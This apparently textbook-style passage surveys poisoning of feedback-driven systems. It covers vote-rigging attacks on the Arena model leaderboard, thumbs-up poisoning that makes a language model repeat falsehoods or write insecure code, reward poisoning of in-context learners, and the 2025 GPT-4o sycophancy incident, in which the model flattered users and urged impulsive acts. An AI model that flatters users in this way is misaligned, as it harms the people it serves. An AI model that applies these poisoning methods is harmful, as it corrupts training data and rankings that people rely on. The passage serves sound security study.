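People falsify the feedback that recommenders learn from. The Amazon sellers who bought five-star reviews did this, and click fraud similarly falsifies advertising records. But there is little public evidence that anyone has steered a production bandit algorithm this way. Zeng and colleagues mention fake reviews and click fraud as reasons to study fake records, but their own tests are simulations.

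In those simulations, the algorithm accepts every record. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a real platform may filter or audit its feedback, and that their model leaves out user identities and collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's taste from the ratings of similar people. The attacker also has to time its fake ratings according to how often the algorithm has pulled each arm, so holding new ratings for review would make the attack harder even if the platform never recognised a fake.

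The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that these systems are safe. Successful fake ratings look like ordinary ones, and a company that discovers an attack has little reason to publicise it.

An attacker may not need fake ratings. In *The Like Trap* (2026), language models play the users of a simulated site that recommends posts similar to those a user has already liked. The attacker adds 200 posts in five stages. When GPT-5.4-nano played the user, it liked many posts from the first two stages during the first 100 rounds. Posts from the third stage reached it between rounds 50 and 150, and those from the last stage mainly after round 100. Most of the models tested liked the attacker's posts more often than ordinary ones, so further feedback would not correct the recommender. The simulation does not show that people would be as easy to lead.

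### Leaderboards that rank models by votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals which models they were. It calculates scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that model A beats model B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400)).

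A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64% of comparisons. The site chooses the scores that best fit all the votes together.

Under Arena's rules of April 2026, each public model typically has the same chance of appearing in a comparison, with some adjustments. In bandit terms, the site explores nearly all the time. A model that false votes have pushed down still appears in comparisons and receives genuine votes, so the attacker cannot rely on a low ranking to cut those votes off.

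However, the sampling is not entirely even. LMArena, as the site was called for a time, said its policy was to serve the best models and to get quick results for new ones. A 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, as reported by The Decoder, found that Google's and OpenAI's models had maximum sampling rates above 34%. The site's operators rejected the study's conclusions. To the extent that a high rank brings a model more comparisons, the ranking influences what data the site collects.

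To rig the votes, an attacker first has to work out which model wrote which answer. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that a simple classifier can do this from word counts. With well-chosen prompts, it recognised most target models with more than 95% accuracy. They also simulated an attack on a copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million real votes. The simulated attacker requested comparisons, voted for the target model when the classifier detected it, and otherwise abstained.

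| Change in the target's rank | Votes needed | Comparisons requested |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

With about 130 models, each appears in roughly one comparison in 65, so the attacker has to request far more comparisons than it votes on.

If the site had no safeguards, the main expense would be training the classifier, at about $440. If the site counted only votes on new prompts, the attacker would need a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each. At that rate, lifting the fifth-placed model to the top would cost about $450,000. An attacker who owns the target model could avoid this expense by hiding a watermark in the model's answers.

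Logins, CAPTCHAs and limits on votes per account also raise the cost of an attack. Huang, Nasr and colleagues told the site about the problem in August 2024. It already had bot protection and rate limits, and by January 2025 it was adding logins and another bot check. It said then that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking.

Spotting the rigged votes themselves is harder. One statistical test caught attackers who voted at random in comparisons without the target, but it missed those who followed the public ranking instead. A site can catch the second group by publishing slightly inaccurate scores, because anyone who copies them votes differently from real users. This also makes the published ranking less accurate for everyone else.

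### Votes on other models

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, showed that an attacker can raise the target's ranking by rigging votes in comparisons where the target does not appear. Suppose the target is just behind a rival and has often beaten some weaker model. A false vote for the weaker model over the rival lowers the rival's score and raises the weaker model's. The target's score also rises, because its past wins now count as wins over a stronger opponent. Similarly, in a linear bandit whose arms share weights, a false reward for one arm changes the estimates for other arms.

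With 20,000 rigged comparisons, or about 1.2% of the 1.7 million votes, this method raised target models by about 10 places on average. Voting only when the target appeared raised them by about 4 places. The target rose by 5 or 6 places even when the site never showed it.

These figures assume that the attacker identifies the models correctly. When it could not identify them in half of the comparisons, the gain fell to between four and six places. Min and colleagues tested identification on the real site but did not rig any votes there. Their classifier, trained on 25 models, identified the source of 161 out of 180 answers to prompts it had not seen. *InterPol* (2026) found in further simulations that better identification reduces the number of comparisons an attacker needs.

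Min and colleagues also tested a filter that discards a vote if the chosen model had less than a 30% chance of winning, based on past results. Their attack still moved the target model up six or seven places in the ranking.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can manipulate a ranking using only honest votes. The attacker writes prompts in a language in which the target model is unusually good, then votes for the better answer. In a data set of about 100,000 real votes on 55 models, adding as many as 10,000 comparisons in Hungarian moved one model from 33rd to 18th place. Filtering out dishonest votes would not stop this attack, but the site could counter it by giving each language or topic equal weight.

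A company that can enter models can also enter copies of a model that usually loses to the target but beats the target's rivals. Ten such copies moved one model from 19th to 4th place. Combining copies with chosen prompts raised models by as many as 45 places.

Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of manipulated votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the data set. In their data, a gain of two or three places took up to 2,000 votes. The same share of the more than 5 million votes on Arena's text leaderboard would be about 100,000. This proportional growth fits with the site's nearly even sampling, which keeps genuine votes coming in for every model. Against UCB, the manipulation needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

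Close rankings can still depend on very few votes. The Decoder reported on research in which removing 0.003% of the ratings changed the top-ranked model. But the researchers could choose the most influential ratings from a complete record, whereas an outside attacker can only add new ones.

### Language models trained on user ratings

Many chatbots let users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers can train the next version on these ratings. Users rate only the answer they receive, so the ratings are a form of bandit feedback. To teach the model a falsehood, an attacker must first get the model to output it, much as the attacker in the five-square corridor first had to get the agent to the target state.

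In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker asks the model to flip a coin and reply that a "wag" is an African jungle animal if it lands heads, or that no such species exists if it lands tails. The attacker then gives the first answer a thumbs-up and the second a thumbs-down. The method works best when both answers are about equally likely, because the model has to state the falsehood often enough for the attacker to reward it, but not so often that training has little left to change.

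They tested this with simulated ratings on Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The attacker supplied 10% of the 2,000 ratings in the training set. When the model had to choose between the true and false statements about wags, it picked the false one 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a wag?" to each prompt. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

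The number of false ratings mattered more than their share of the total. In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time without an attack and 73% of the time with 100 false ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary ratings do little to cancel the false ones because they concern other subjects. A falsehood about an obscure subject is therefore partly protected, like a suppressed arm, because little genuine feedback corrects it.

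The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. With up to 5,000 ratings, 40% of them false, it went back to its original answers about wags and financial news. It took 10,000 ratings, half of them from the attacker, for the model to repeat the falsehood in 16% of answers. It was easier to make the model write insecure code, which appeared in 60% of its solutions after 200 false ratings. This may be because the model could already write such code and training only had to make it do so more often.

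The results also depended on the training method. The main results come from KTO, which learns from single ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the figures for the false claim about wags were only 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open answers, although the paper describes the effects as comparable.

A company could look for prompts that dictate the possible answers, and it could check each update on clean data before releasing it. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) tested the second defense on a system that uses feedback to revise its own written instructions. False feedback repeatedly produced the rule the attacker wanted, but the rule never outperformed the existing instructions in a final test on clean data. The system adopted the rule in runs where 5%, 10% or 20% of the test data were also false.

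### A failure without an attacker

Genuine ratings can mislead a system too. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Because several things changed at once, the case does not show how much damage the ratings would have done alone.

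Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the company judged this trial partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial could easily miss that the model had learned to please users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because the users' response was positive. It began restoring the previous version on April 28.

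OpenAI describes no attack, and the users' ratings were apparently sincere, so a filter for fake ratings would not have helped. As in the oracle attack on a bandit algorithm, the system scored well on the rewards it received, but those rewards were a poor measure of what its operator wanted. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good.

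### Learning within a prompt

Some neural networks can act as bandit algorithms without any change to their weights, which is called in-context reinforcement learning. The network receives a list of its past pulls and rewards as part of its input, then picks the next arm. Developers train it beforehand on many different bandit problems so that it can learn from such a list.

Freezing an ordinary policy protects it from false rewards, but freezing a network that takes past rewards as input does not. Attacking those rewards is evasion in the sense that the weights stay fixed, but each false reward also influences later pulls, as in poisoning. Deleting the list of past rewards from the input removes all the false ones at once.

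Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, trained a learner on simulated attacks, an approach that the impossibility theorem limits but does not rule out. They trained attackers and a network together on 200 problems, showing the network the best arm in each. The attackers could falsify rewards in 40% of rounds, chosen at random, by adding a fixed amount for each arm.

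Each test had five arms, with mean rewards between 0 and 1, and lasted 500 rounds. Choosing at random would give an average regret of about 167.

| Algorithm | Regret without attack | Under an attack trained against it | Under a random attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with adversarial training | 13.0 | 24.2 | 38.7 |
| Same network without it | 11.5 | 59.4 | 37.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 | 34.2 |
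| A version of UCB designed for false rewards | 15.8 | 82.5 | 31.8 |

Adversarial training more than halved the network's regret under an attack designed for it, but made the network perform slightly worse when there was no attack. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that the network learned what kinds of problems to expect and could therefore discount implausible rewards. The standard algorithms did not have this information.

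The random attack adds an arbitrary fixed amount to each arm's rewards. It harmed the adversarially trained network more than the attack designed for that network did, and adversarial training brought no benefit against it. The network had apparently learned to resist attacks like those in its training, and was less able to resist other false rewards.

Attackers that took earlier rounds into account were also more effective, raising the trained network's regret to 88. Training against such attackers reduced that regret to 37 but raised regret without an attack from about 14 to 21.

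The method also depends on knowing the best arm in every training problem. When the training examples showed the second-best arm 30% of the time, regret under attack rose from 24 to 41. Sasnauskas and colleagues argue that the problem matters for language-model agents, whose prompts often include material from outside tools. Their bandit experiments used a small four-layer network, so the results don't measure how well a large language model would recover.
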